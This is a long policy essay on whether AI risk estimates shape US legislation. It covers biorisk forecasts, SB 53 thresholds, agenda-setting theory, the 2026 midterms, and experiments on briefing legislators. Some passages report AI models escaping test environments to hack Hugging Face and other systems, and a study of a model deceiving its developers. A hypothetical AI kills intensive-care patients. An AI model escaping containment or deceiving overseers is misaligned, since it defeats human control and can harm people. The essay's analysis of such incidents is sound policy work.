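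Forecasts of future events are easier to check, at least when the outcome will be known soon. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

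In mid-2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, while others had only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did (roughly four people), compared with 6.6% of the group without AI (roughly five). Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%, while people with strong forecasting records predicted 16%.

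The trial is a reason not to treat a specialist's estimate as a measurement. However, it had too few successes to rule out a modest benefit from the AI of 2025, and it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

It also shows how little one good experiment may change a risk estimate. After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said that a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful would roughly double the estimate. Before the trial, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, another 200-fold range. The forecasts moved noticeably closer together afterwards, which may matter as much to a legislature as the change in the median.

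Expert agreement cannot show that the final number is right. An insurer can compare a flood model with past floods, but the disasters that AI risk models describe have not happened. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found only limited research that gives explicit risk estimates for frontier AI. The workshop's participants expected the field to need several competing models, as climate science does. If the models' estimates of total damage differ but they all show the same safeguard preventing the most damage, officials can still use them to decide what to do first.

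### Whether such numbers should inform policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. There is no record of similar events to base an estimate on, and they think putting a number on speculation makes it look more authoritative than it is. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would not help, because people are worried about systems that do not yet exist.

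Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. They also say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. His objection to their second claim is fair, but it doesn't show that the risk estimates are reliable.

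*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends the estimates on the grounds that probabilities let people keep track of who has been right, which vague warnings do not. The Active Site trial supports this, since the virologists' error would have been hard to see if they had only said that AI might help novices. But the argument works best for events whose outcomes will be known soon, and nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in time to use the result.

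Much of the disagreement disappears when people specify which risk they mean. SaferAI's ransomware estimate is based partly on actual payments and recovery costs, and at least one experiment supports one step in the estimates for biological attacks. The criticism is strongest for estimates of extinction risk, because every factor in them is a matter of judgement.

Even a very wide estimate can be enough to make some decisions. A measure that halved the harm on SaferAI's ransomware route would save between $4.4 million and $875 million a year. It would be worth adopting anywhere in that range if it cost $1 million a year, but not on these grounds if it cost $2 billion. At $100 million, the answer would depend on the true saving, and in such cases a better model could reasonably change a legislator's vote.

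Someone must also choose which end of the range to act on. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes how a cautious regulator can use the upper end and one worried about needless burdens can use the lower end. For the ransomware route, this choice alone changes the figure about 200-fold. It is a political decision about how much risk to accept, and more research would make it matter less but would not remove it.

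### Where the numbers in US law came from

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) contains several numbers that a risk model might have produced. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures for harm.

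A rule of thumb shows how large a model 10^26 operations can train. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or fragment of a word in the training text). About two of the six process the token, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text:

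6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

This model is just over the threshold, and with half as much text it would be well under. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A trillion-parameter model that used 50 billion for each token would need about 6 × 10^24 operations for the full amount of text, roughly a seventeenth of the threshold.

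SB 53 includes the computation used for later fine-tuning and other modifications in the total, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. It does not count the computation a model uses after deployment, which also affects what the model can do. In the simulated network attack, success kept rising as testers let models work for longer.

The 10^26 threshold first appeared in President Biden's executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls it arbitrary and says that the largest models of the time all fell below it, though some were already capable enough for harmful uses. It estimates GPT-4 at 2.2 × 10^25, about a fifth of the threshold.

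The compute thresholds are not entirely arbitrary. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drawing on work by Heim and Koessler, describes 10^26 operations as above the frontier, where new capabilities are hard to predict, and 10^25, the level the EU chose, as at the frontier. So there was a reason to put the line just beyond the models people had experience with, though it was not based on a calculation of expected harm.

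The threshold also kept the number of regulated companies small. Clark (2024) guessed in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that very few US companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but that many had spent more than $10 million.

The $500 million revenue test seems to have no published calculation behind it. It is used to divide duties between companies. According to a California State Assembly analysis, large developers must publish detailed safety frameworks, while those that meet only the compute threshold publish a shorter report. Revenue is a sensible guide to whether a company can afford the paperwork, but a poor guide to whether its model is dangerous, because a start-up with rich investors and almost no sales could train a model as capable as a large company's.

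The bill's casualty figure fell from more than 100 people in an earlier California State Assembly analysis to 50 in the final law, while the $1 billion figure stayed the same. Treating the two figures as equivalent values each casualty at $10 million in the earlier version and $20 million in the final law. The bioterrorism estimate above equates 10,000 deaths with $120 billion in damage, or $12 million per death. The legislature's numbers are therefore close to those that risk analysts use, but no published risk model appears to have produced them or the change from 100 to 50.

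A risk model would also have measured total annual harm, while the law is aimed at rare disasters. In SaferAI's ransomware route, 128 successful attacks a year cost about $0.8 million each, or about $102 million in total. Even if AI multiplied the number of attacks until the annual total passed $1 billion, each incident would still fall far short of the legal definition.

The biggest gap in the definition is that it sets no probability threshold. It sets how bad an event must be, but requires only that the risk be foreseeable and material. If an AI model raised the annual chance of a deadly epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6%, a regulator would need to decide whether that increase met the definition. Risk models could help with that decision, even though they played no visible part in choosing the definition's other numbers.

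Risk estimates are less likely to replace the compute threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend any changes, starting by 1 January 2027, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the criteria include how complex it is to determine which models the law covers and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A company can calculate its training computation before it starts training, and an auditor can check the result, but neither is true of an expected harm with a 200-fold range.

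Anterola and colleagues made a similar choice when they proposed a threshold for hacking ability. A model would trigger stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole simulated network attack at least some of the time. They say this threshold would stand even if their estimates of the damage were wrong.

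## How a technology gets legislators' attention

Legislators can use a risk estimate only after they have taken up its subject. Political scientists use the term "agenda-setting" for the process that determines which subjects legislators take up. Three accounts of this process differ on the role of expert analysis.

### Streams, bursts and sudden events

John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with people working on US health and transport policy. He describes three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials notice a problem through an accident, complaints about an existing programme or a change in a statistic they follow. In the proposal stream, specialists spend years drafting and discarding ideas. The political stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. Legislation can advance when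 someone joins all three during a policy window, a short period when officials are worried about a problem, a proposal is ready and political conditions allow action.

Kingdon found that researchers had more influence on which options officials considered than on which problems they noticed. Officials could still learn of a danger from a risk model, as they do from a rising accident rate, but if Kingdon is right, a model would more often help by improving a proposal. It would also have to be ready in advance, because the opportunity to legislate can pass before researchers can finish a study.

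In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones ask why most policies barely change for years and then change a great deal at once. A legislature can attend to only a few subjects at a time, so it leaves the rest to small groups of committees, agencies and companies that are mostly content with existing policy. Change comes when critics persuade people to see the subject differently and find another institution willing to consider their case. In the US, people came to see nuclear power as a danger rather than as progress, and its critics went to the courts, state regulators and other congressional committees. Orders for new reactors had almost stopped even before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

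If attention moves like this, analysts can produce sound evidence for years with no visible effect. Suppose a good risk model raises the chance of a law by 20 percentage points in one year out of ten and has no effect in the other nine. Its average effect is two percentage points a year, but a donor who checked in one of those nine years would conclude that it had achieved nothing.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares how Congress reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland treats these as focusing events, which are sudden, rare events that do harm or reveal a danger, and that officials and the public learn of at almost the same time. After earthquakes, an organised community of scientists and engineers pressed for measures to reduce damage from future ones. There was no comparable community for hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about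 relief for the victims. The response to a disaster therefore depended partly on how well experts had organised beforehand.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He found that organised business does best when an issue has low salience, meaning that the public and politicians rarely think about it without being prompted. With few voters paying attention, politicians defer to managers' expertise and leave the details to working groups that managers dominate. Politicians have a reason to overrule managers when many voters are paying attention.

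For AI, this means that independent analysis is most needed as an alternative to the companies' expertise when the public is paying little attention, but that is also when legislators gain least by listening to it. Strong public attention could get a bill passed and still leave companies and officials to settle its technical clauses in private.

### Claude Mythos and the June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and it limited access to selected partners. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, afterwards called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives. It also reports that Kevin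 Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves new medicines. This was a large change in what officials would discuss, because the administration had mostly tried to remove obstacles to AI.

The resulting policy was much milder. The White House planned to release an executive order on 21 May, at a ceremony with technology executives. A leaked draft set up a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government 90 days of early access to their most powerful models. The White House withdrew the order at the last minute, after technology executives objected and the president and his advisers raised concerns. On 2 June President Trump signed a largely similar version that reduced the early access period to 30 days.

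The order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. It also called for classified tests of models' hacking ability and a threshold at which a model might fall under the scheme. So by alarming officials, the demonstration created a demand for evaluations that they had not needed before.

It created no new duty for AI developers. Both versions of the scheme were voluntary, so the objections deprived the government of 60 days of access, but not of a binding rule. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let a centre in the Commerce Department test their models before release. CSIS concludes that worries about Mythos did very little to change the administration's overall approach. In Kingdon's terms, a new problem emerged suddenly, but the proposal that survived was close to what companies were already doing.

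The evidence that Mythos led to the order is fairly good. CSIS traces the order directly to the model, the order came less than two months after it, and the order deals with the same danger that Anthropic had described. But OpenAI released a model with similar abilities soon after Mythos, and that may account for some of the effect. The evidence on why 90 days became 30 is weaker. CSIS says only that the change likely reflects a compromise between officials worried about security and others sympathetic to the industry. Nobody has published the internal discussions that would settle it.

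The episode supports Segerie's view that demonstrations move officials more than forecasts do. CSIS mentions no estimate of expected harm in its account of how the order came about. The demonstration came from a company with a commercial interest in appearing both powerful and careful. Independent researchers may find it harder to get a Treasury secretary to call a meeting.

### Attention in Congress and the states

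Mythos also got attention in Congress. At a House subcommittee's roundtable in April, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that members at the meeting also asked about fabricated pornography, the climate, chatbots that handle government data, and how a district could attract AI firms. A risk model of cyberattacks would have addressed only one of these subjects.

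Counts of members of Congress concerned about AI depend heavily on the criteria used. *What Washington Says About AGI* used AI models to find and score members' public statements, and found roughly 20 members who took AGI seriously. Some of them, such as the Republican representatives Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, worried only about losing a race to China, which is more likely to turn a member against regulation than towards it. Segerie counted 40 members by mid-2026, but included anyone who had publicly discussed loss of control or AGI, so the difference between the two counts isn't evidence of growth.

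Members can also become alarmed without doing much about it. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Dusty Johnson telling an earlier House hearing that he suspected the testimony had scared many of the committee's members. Congress had still passed no law on frontier models when members arrived at the April roundtable with similar fears.

CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) describes a study of more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 by state and federal politicians, news outlets and the public. State legislators' attention followed that of their constituents, especially politically engaged partisans, and that of members of Congress. State media had a more moderate influence. The study found no substantial effect from presidents or from national outlets such as CNN and Fox News.

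If the same holds for AI, a report that gets national coverage may have little effect on state legislators in California or New York unless local voters or members of Congress discuss it. Tweets are an imperfect guide, though, because a legislator can tweet about a subject without ever drafting a bill on it.

### What voters say about AI

Polls in the autumn of 2026 gave wildly different impressions of how much AI mattered to Americans, mostly because they asked different questions.

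| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue for your vote, in your own words | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI |
| NBC exit poll, November | How much data centres mattered to your vote for Congress | 23% said crucial, 33% a major factor |
| NBC exit poll, November | Whether AI will do society more harm or more good | Two-thirds said more harm |
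| Poll reported by Politico, September | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 63% said at least moderate |

The two October polls come from *Was this the AI election?* (2026) and the September poll from *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (2026), both by Hashim, Irwin and Ford. They write for Transformer, a newsletter whose publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.

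In the exit poll, 56% of voters gave data centres a lot of weight, more than a hundred times the share who named AI or data centres in the New York Times poll. The New York Times poll let each voter name only one issue, while the exit poll let voters give a lot of weight to several. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more voters gave weight to corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than to data centres. The New York Times question comes closer to measuring salience, because it did not prompt people to think about AI.

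It is also unclear how much of the 56% concerned AI itself. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, say the question was about data centres, while Hiscott and Hendrycks say it also covered AI. The distinction matters because people dislike data centres for reasons that have little to do with mass harm. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed building data centres in their community. When the researchers asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

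Most Americans already believe AI could be very dangerous, but few of them choose a candidate for that reason. A better risk estimate would not obviously change this. Someone who thinks there is a moderate risk of human extinction can see that the problem is serious without a more exact figure, but lacks a reason to put it ahead of rent or petrol prices. A better estimate might be more useful to legislators, who have to choose between particular rules.

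### The 2026 midterms

The November midterms tested how much this concern swayed voters. Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 of the 435 House seats, according to *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* by Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth largest reason for the backlash. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. That judgement deserves some weight because it comes from a newsletter about AI policy, which has an incentive to make AI look important.

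Campaigns treated AI as more important than the October polls suggested it was. Before the vote, Hashim and colleagues found that the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in its published messaging for almost half of the key battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising. One advertisement in Montana showed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warning of human extinction, so at least one expert reached voters without a hearing or a report.

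Brad Carson, a former congressman who co-founded Public First, a campaign group that wants stricter regulation, argues that politicians may care about an issue few voters put first if those few care enough to switch sides. Hashim and colleagues similarly compare AI to gun safety and abortion. The August survey modestly supports this idea. Opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This is only a correlation, however, and many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres, so some voters may have adopted the view of a candidate they already preferred.

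Voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures restricting data centres, according to Talking Points Memo. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. The results are good evidence that people can organise against a building they can see, but much weaker evidence about whether they support testing AI models.

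Both sides of the argument over AI regulation also spent heavily. The totals and results below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), and the names of the funders mainly from The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
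| Funders include | Anthropic, which gave $40 million in 2026 | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time |

Leading the Future has a higher win rate than Public First, 85% against 59%, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. In the March primaries, its Republican affiliate spent about $748,000 on Chris Gober and $511,000 on Jessica Steinmann in Texas races that were never close, as Transformer reported. Public First spent on closer races. These rates don't measure how many results the money changed.

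The most expensive direct fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act on frontier models, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, whom observers already expected to win, according to Fortune (2026). Lasher also had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. The result is therefore not clear evidence that sponsoring an AI bill hurts a legislator's chances.

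By the autumn, industry-funded groups were struggling. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). An Intercept analysis, summarised in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), found that the two largest AI networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. The Intercept links this retreat from general elections to public hostility. That would fit Culpepper's finding, since few people follow a primary and many follow a general election. But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Public First also largely withdrew from general elections, even though it had public opinion on its side. Both groups may simply have found that spending has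 more effect in primaries.

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI bills, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, both won House seats in the election with help from Public First. They will bring to Congress knowledge of how to write an AI law, which funding another risk model could not have provided.

### Waiting for a disaster

Some people who want laws on mass harm expect political support to follow without further effort once AI causes a small disaster, or "warning shot". In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues against relying on this. She says an event can change someone's mind only if they already know that this kind of evidence would show AI to be dangerous, they can recognise it quickly, and it points to an appropriate next step.

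Elmore imagines an AI system that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it decides that this would reduce suffering and cost. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while lawyers offer other explanations to protect their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, many people believe a different explanation or have stopped paying attention. She also gives real examples, including the response to an Anthropic experiment that showed something like an AI model deceiving its developers. Researchers had long said that such deception would be a reason to stop, but experts argued over whether the experiment counted.

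*Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives another list, in which a useful event is timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected. This is compatible with Elmore's list, because people can know in advance what an event would mean, as she wants, without expecting it to happen yet. She describes her own reaction to ChatGPT in this way. She had long believed that a computer able to hold a conversation would mean that human-level AI was close, and was shocked when one appeared.

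Elmore concludes that advocates should do the same persuasive work whether or not a disaster is coming. This conclusion suits her interests because she runs a campaign group, and one reader of her essay disagrees with it. The reader suggests that if opportunities come in short bursts, advocates should keep finished proposals in reserve and avoid risking their credibility on warnings that sound extreme today. Kingdon's account supports having proposals ready, while Birkland's example of earthquake experts supports Elmore's case for organising early.

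Events in the summer of 2026 provided a partial test. OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. On 23 July two representatives introduced a bill to let the government order the shutdown of dangerous AI systems. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the incident. The incident met Elmore's conditions about as well as any real event could be expected to, because it was easy to recognise, advocates had warned of something like it for years, and it suggested an obvious next step.

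On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His warning spread widely, and within days dozens of lawmakers were promoting proposals to regulate AI models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the paper that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. This was an exaggeration, since researchers had testified to Congress before, but it fits Segerie's belief that few officials have ever had a serious conversation about the risk. Coxon offered no new estimate of the risk, but officials may find an insider's resignation easier to judge than a calculation.

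No law followed before the election. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that the House had four working days left when Congress returned on 14 September. Trump dismissed the need for guardrails, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that emergency regulation would make the US lose the race with China. Democrats were divided between a ban on superintelligence, tougher safety reviews and compulsory reporting.

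This is better evidence that a lack of political will held up legislation than that a lack of research did. A risk model could not have given the House more working days. It might have reduced the disagreement between those who wanted a ban and those who wanted safety reviews, because the case for a ban depends largely on how likely a loss of control is. But even a united Democratic Party would have faced a Republican speaker and a president who opposed the whole idea.

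The test is only partial because the Hugging Face incident killed nobody, and a disaster that killed thousands could overcome opposition that a hack did not. Even then, an AI disaster might be less visible than Birkland's events. Everyone can see an oil spill at once, but the public may learn of an AI incident only when a company discloses it. Rep. Greg Casar's office wrote in a letter asking Johnson for hearings that Anthropic's models left their test environment to hack others on three occasions, and that the company took months to notice. Rules that made companies look for such incidents and report them quickly would give officials more focusing events to respond to, but those rules would have to be passed first.

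An election can open a policy window even without a disaster. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advised AI policy groups to spend their time preparing for the window just after the midterms, which the next primaries will close. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law on frontier models in the first months of 2027, and thinks Trump might sign it. But Wiblin thinks an AI bill, though it could probably get through the Senate, would struggle to survive a veto. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives.

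## Whether expert briefings change what legislators do

Anyone who wants to use the months after the midterms will have to make their case to legislators, mostly in emails and short meetings. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, 2023) describes a review of 30 years of federal bills on behavioural health, in which bills that explicitly mentioned scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law. The evidence may not have been the reason, because legislators with experienced staff and popular bills are more likely both to cite research and to get their bills passed.

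Researchers can get round this problem by randomly choosing which legislators receive a message or briefing. The two groups should then be alike on average, so any later difference in behaviour probably comes from the message or briefing. Several experiments have done this, measuring responses that range from opening an email to adopting a policy. Far fewer of them measure the more demanding responses.

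### Opening a message

Only one of the experiments, Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), is about AI. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition software. Others gave neutral information with a fact sheet. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and international competition and one about ethics, and all of them invited legislators to a webinar that December.

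Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked a link to the further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, and they treat the two as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 5% of the control offices had engaged, for example, expert information would have raised the figure to 6.4%.

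Engagement of this kind is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. A click takes a second, nobody else sees it, and an aide may have made it. A legislator might also open a fact sheet to argue against it. Votes are public, and a legislator can lose donors or allies over one.

The experiment is still useful to people who want AI laws, because legislators can't learn from a message they ignore. Schiff and Schiff found that offices in states without AI legislation were significantly more likely to engage. Many more states have passed AI laws since then, so the same email might attract less interest today. The ethical and economic versions did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party. The experiment did not test how legislators respond to an estimate of how likely AI is to cause mass harm.

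*Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) provides a larger set of results on opening emails, on a different subject. The emails, about child maltreatment and its later effects on mental health, went to 6,509 state legislators. One group received figures for their own state and an estimate of what maltreatment costs the state's public services. A second received only the state figures, and a control group received only national figures.

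| First email | Opened it | Clicked on the policy brief | Asked to consult the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| State figures and costs | 22.8% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| State figures only | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| National figures only | 18.5% | 2.9% | 0.2% |

More people opened the version of the email that mentioned costs, probably because the costs appeared in the subject line, but they were no more likely to go on to the brief. Of the 6,509 legislators, 16 asked for a consultation after the first email.

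The extra openings came entirely from Democrats, 28.4% of whom opened the version with costs, compared with 19.3% who opened the national version. Among Republicans, 17.4% opened the version with costs and 17.8% opened the national version. This surprised Purtle and colleagues, because Republican legislators had valued economic evidence more than Democrats did in earlier surveys. Legislators' stated preferences about research may not reliably predict what they read.

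Even the effect on openings is uncertain. The researchers gave every legislator in a state the same version so that colleagues would not share different ones, which means they assigned versions to 50 states rather than to 6,509 individuals. Legislators in the same state also tend to behave alike, perhaps because they share email systems or staff, so the sample contains about as much information as a few hundred independent legislators would. Once the analysis allowed for this, the difference in openings was no longer statistically significant.

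People promoting a risk model may get recipients to open an email by citing a headline figure for expected damage, but they need to put the main finding in the email itself, because only about one in six of those who opened the first message clicked on the brief.

### Changing a belief

Officials who look at research often change their minds, at least when the subject is not too political. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 764 local officials in Brazil, most of them mayors. Each official estimated how much an early childhood programme would improve test scores in their own municipality. They could then buy the result of a real study with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average, they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36.

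Officials who saw a result moved their own estimate about a third of the way towards it. An official who had expected a gain of 0.6 units and learned that the study found 0.3 would typically settle on about 0.5. Officials took unwelcome results as seriously as welcome ones. Roughly a quarter did not appear to change their estimate, though some may have made changes too small for the answer scale to record.

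Danish politicians were less open-minded about a more ideological subject. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard and colleagues showed 954 politicians figures comparing public and private service providers. The politicians were worse at interpreting the figures when the correct answer conflicted with their existing attitudes. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, giving them more evidence increased the influence of those attitudes on their interpretations.

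The two studies may have found different results because of their topics. Few Brazilian mayors have a political identity tied to young children's test scores, while privatisation divides left from right in Denmark. AI risk has so far been closer to the Brazilian case, since both US parties have members who worry about it. If the parties take opposing positions on it, as they began to do over data centres in 2026, a good risk estimate will probably persuade fewer of the legislators who aren't already convinced.

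Officials can also draw too broad a lesson from a surprising result. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) began with a trial covering 734,070 people in Illinois, which found that small payments did not get more families to open college savings accounts. Several states already offered such payments. The researchers asked state officials who run these and similar schemes to predict the result, then told a random selection of the officials what it was.

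The officials had been too optimistic. Those who learned the disappointing result became less interested in expanding the payments and more interested in evaluating them further, but their support for policy experiments in general also fell. In a sample of the American public, people still supported experiments after seeing the same result, though they trusted the institutions that ran the trial less.

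AI risk modellers should expect surprises of this kind. In the Active Site trial, for example, the AI models of 2025 helped novices in the laboratory far less than virologists had forecast. A legislator who had relied on that forecast might reasonably lower their estimate of that risk, but could also conclude that risk modelling as a whole is unreliable. Modellers can make that conclusion less likely by telling officials in advance which results would change their estimates and by how much.

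### Taking a public position

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) tested whether a briefing makes legislators more likely to cosponsor a bill. Cosponsoring goes further than reading about a bill because it puts the legislator's name on the public record. The experiment took place in a southern state legislature with part-time members and few staff. It covered 76 of the 99 lower-house members and 16 bills to help military veterans.

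For each legislator, Zelizer chose four of the 16 bills at random. A staff member of the legislature's bipartisan Veterans Caucus met the legislator, handed over a one-page report on each of the four bills and explained the problem it addressed, how it would change the law and what it would cost. The staffer passed on no political information, such as which groups supported a bill, and the caucus endorsed none of the bills. Zelizer could then compare 304 pairs of legislator and bill with a briefing to 912 without one.

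Legislators cosponsored 8.1% of the bills they had not been briefed on and 13.5% of those they had, an increase of about two-thirds. The effect was nearly the same for bills that reached the floor, which every member would have learned of anyway, so the briefings probably did more than make legislators aware that the bills existed.

One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which the briefing pointed out. Legislators who had heard about the error were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill, even though its sponsor had corrected it by then. This result comes from a single bill that Zelizer picked out afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. But it suggests that analysis can change which bills legislators support as well as how many.

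The briefings mostly affected legislators who already tended to cosponsor other bills by the same sponsor, and had little effect on the rest. Zelizer concludes that better information can make a legislature more polarised by helping members act on the views they already lean towards. He also doubts that a one-page report would sway US senators on a subject as prominent as Barack Obama's health care law.

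Who gives the briefing also seems to matter. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments between 2016 and 2018 in which three lobbyists supplied policy research. The first experiment was again in the southern legislature, where a caucus staffer and a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues there each gave some of the briefings, presenting the same information in person. The other three took place in a northern state with a well-staffed, year-round legislature, where the lobbyists worked for colleges and universities.

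| Who provided the research | Legislators in the experiment | Form of contact | Measure of support | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucus staffer, 2016 | 81 | Meeting | Cosponsoring a bill | Up about 4 points |
| Veterans' advocate, 2016 | The same 81 | Meeting | Cosponsoring a bill | No increase |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | 210 | Two emails per issue | Tweeting support | No increase |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | 206 | Email and post | Tweeting support | No increase |
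| Head of a trade association, 2018 | 196 | Email | Tweeting support | No tweets from anyone |

The comparison between the staffer and the advocate is the most informative, because only the messenger differed. Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators trust a nonpartisan employee of the legislature more than someone promoting a cause. But the advocate was assigned only 24 legislators and four bills for each, and these 96 combinations of legislator and bill are too few to rule out a modest benefit from his meetings.

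The emails are weaker evidence that lobbying doesn't work. A legislator might support a budget item without tweeting about it, and several offices replied favourably in private. The lobbyists also got involved late, when the proposals were largely settled. A lobbyist who helps draft a bill may have far more influence than one who circulates a fact sheet about it afterwards.

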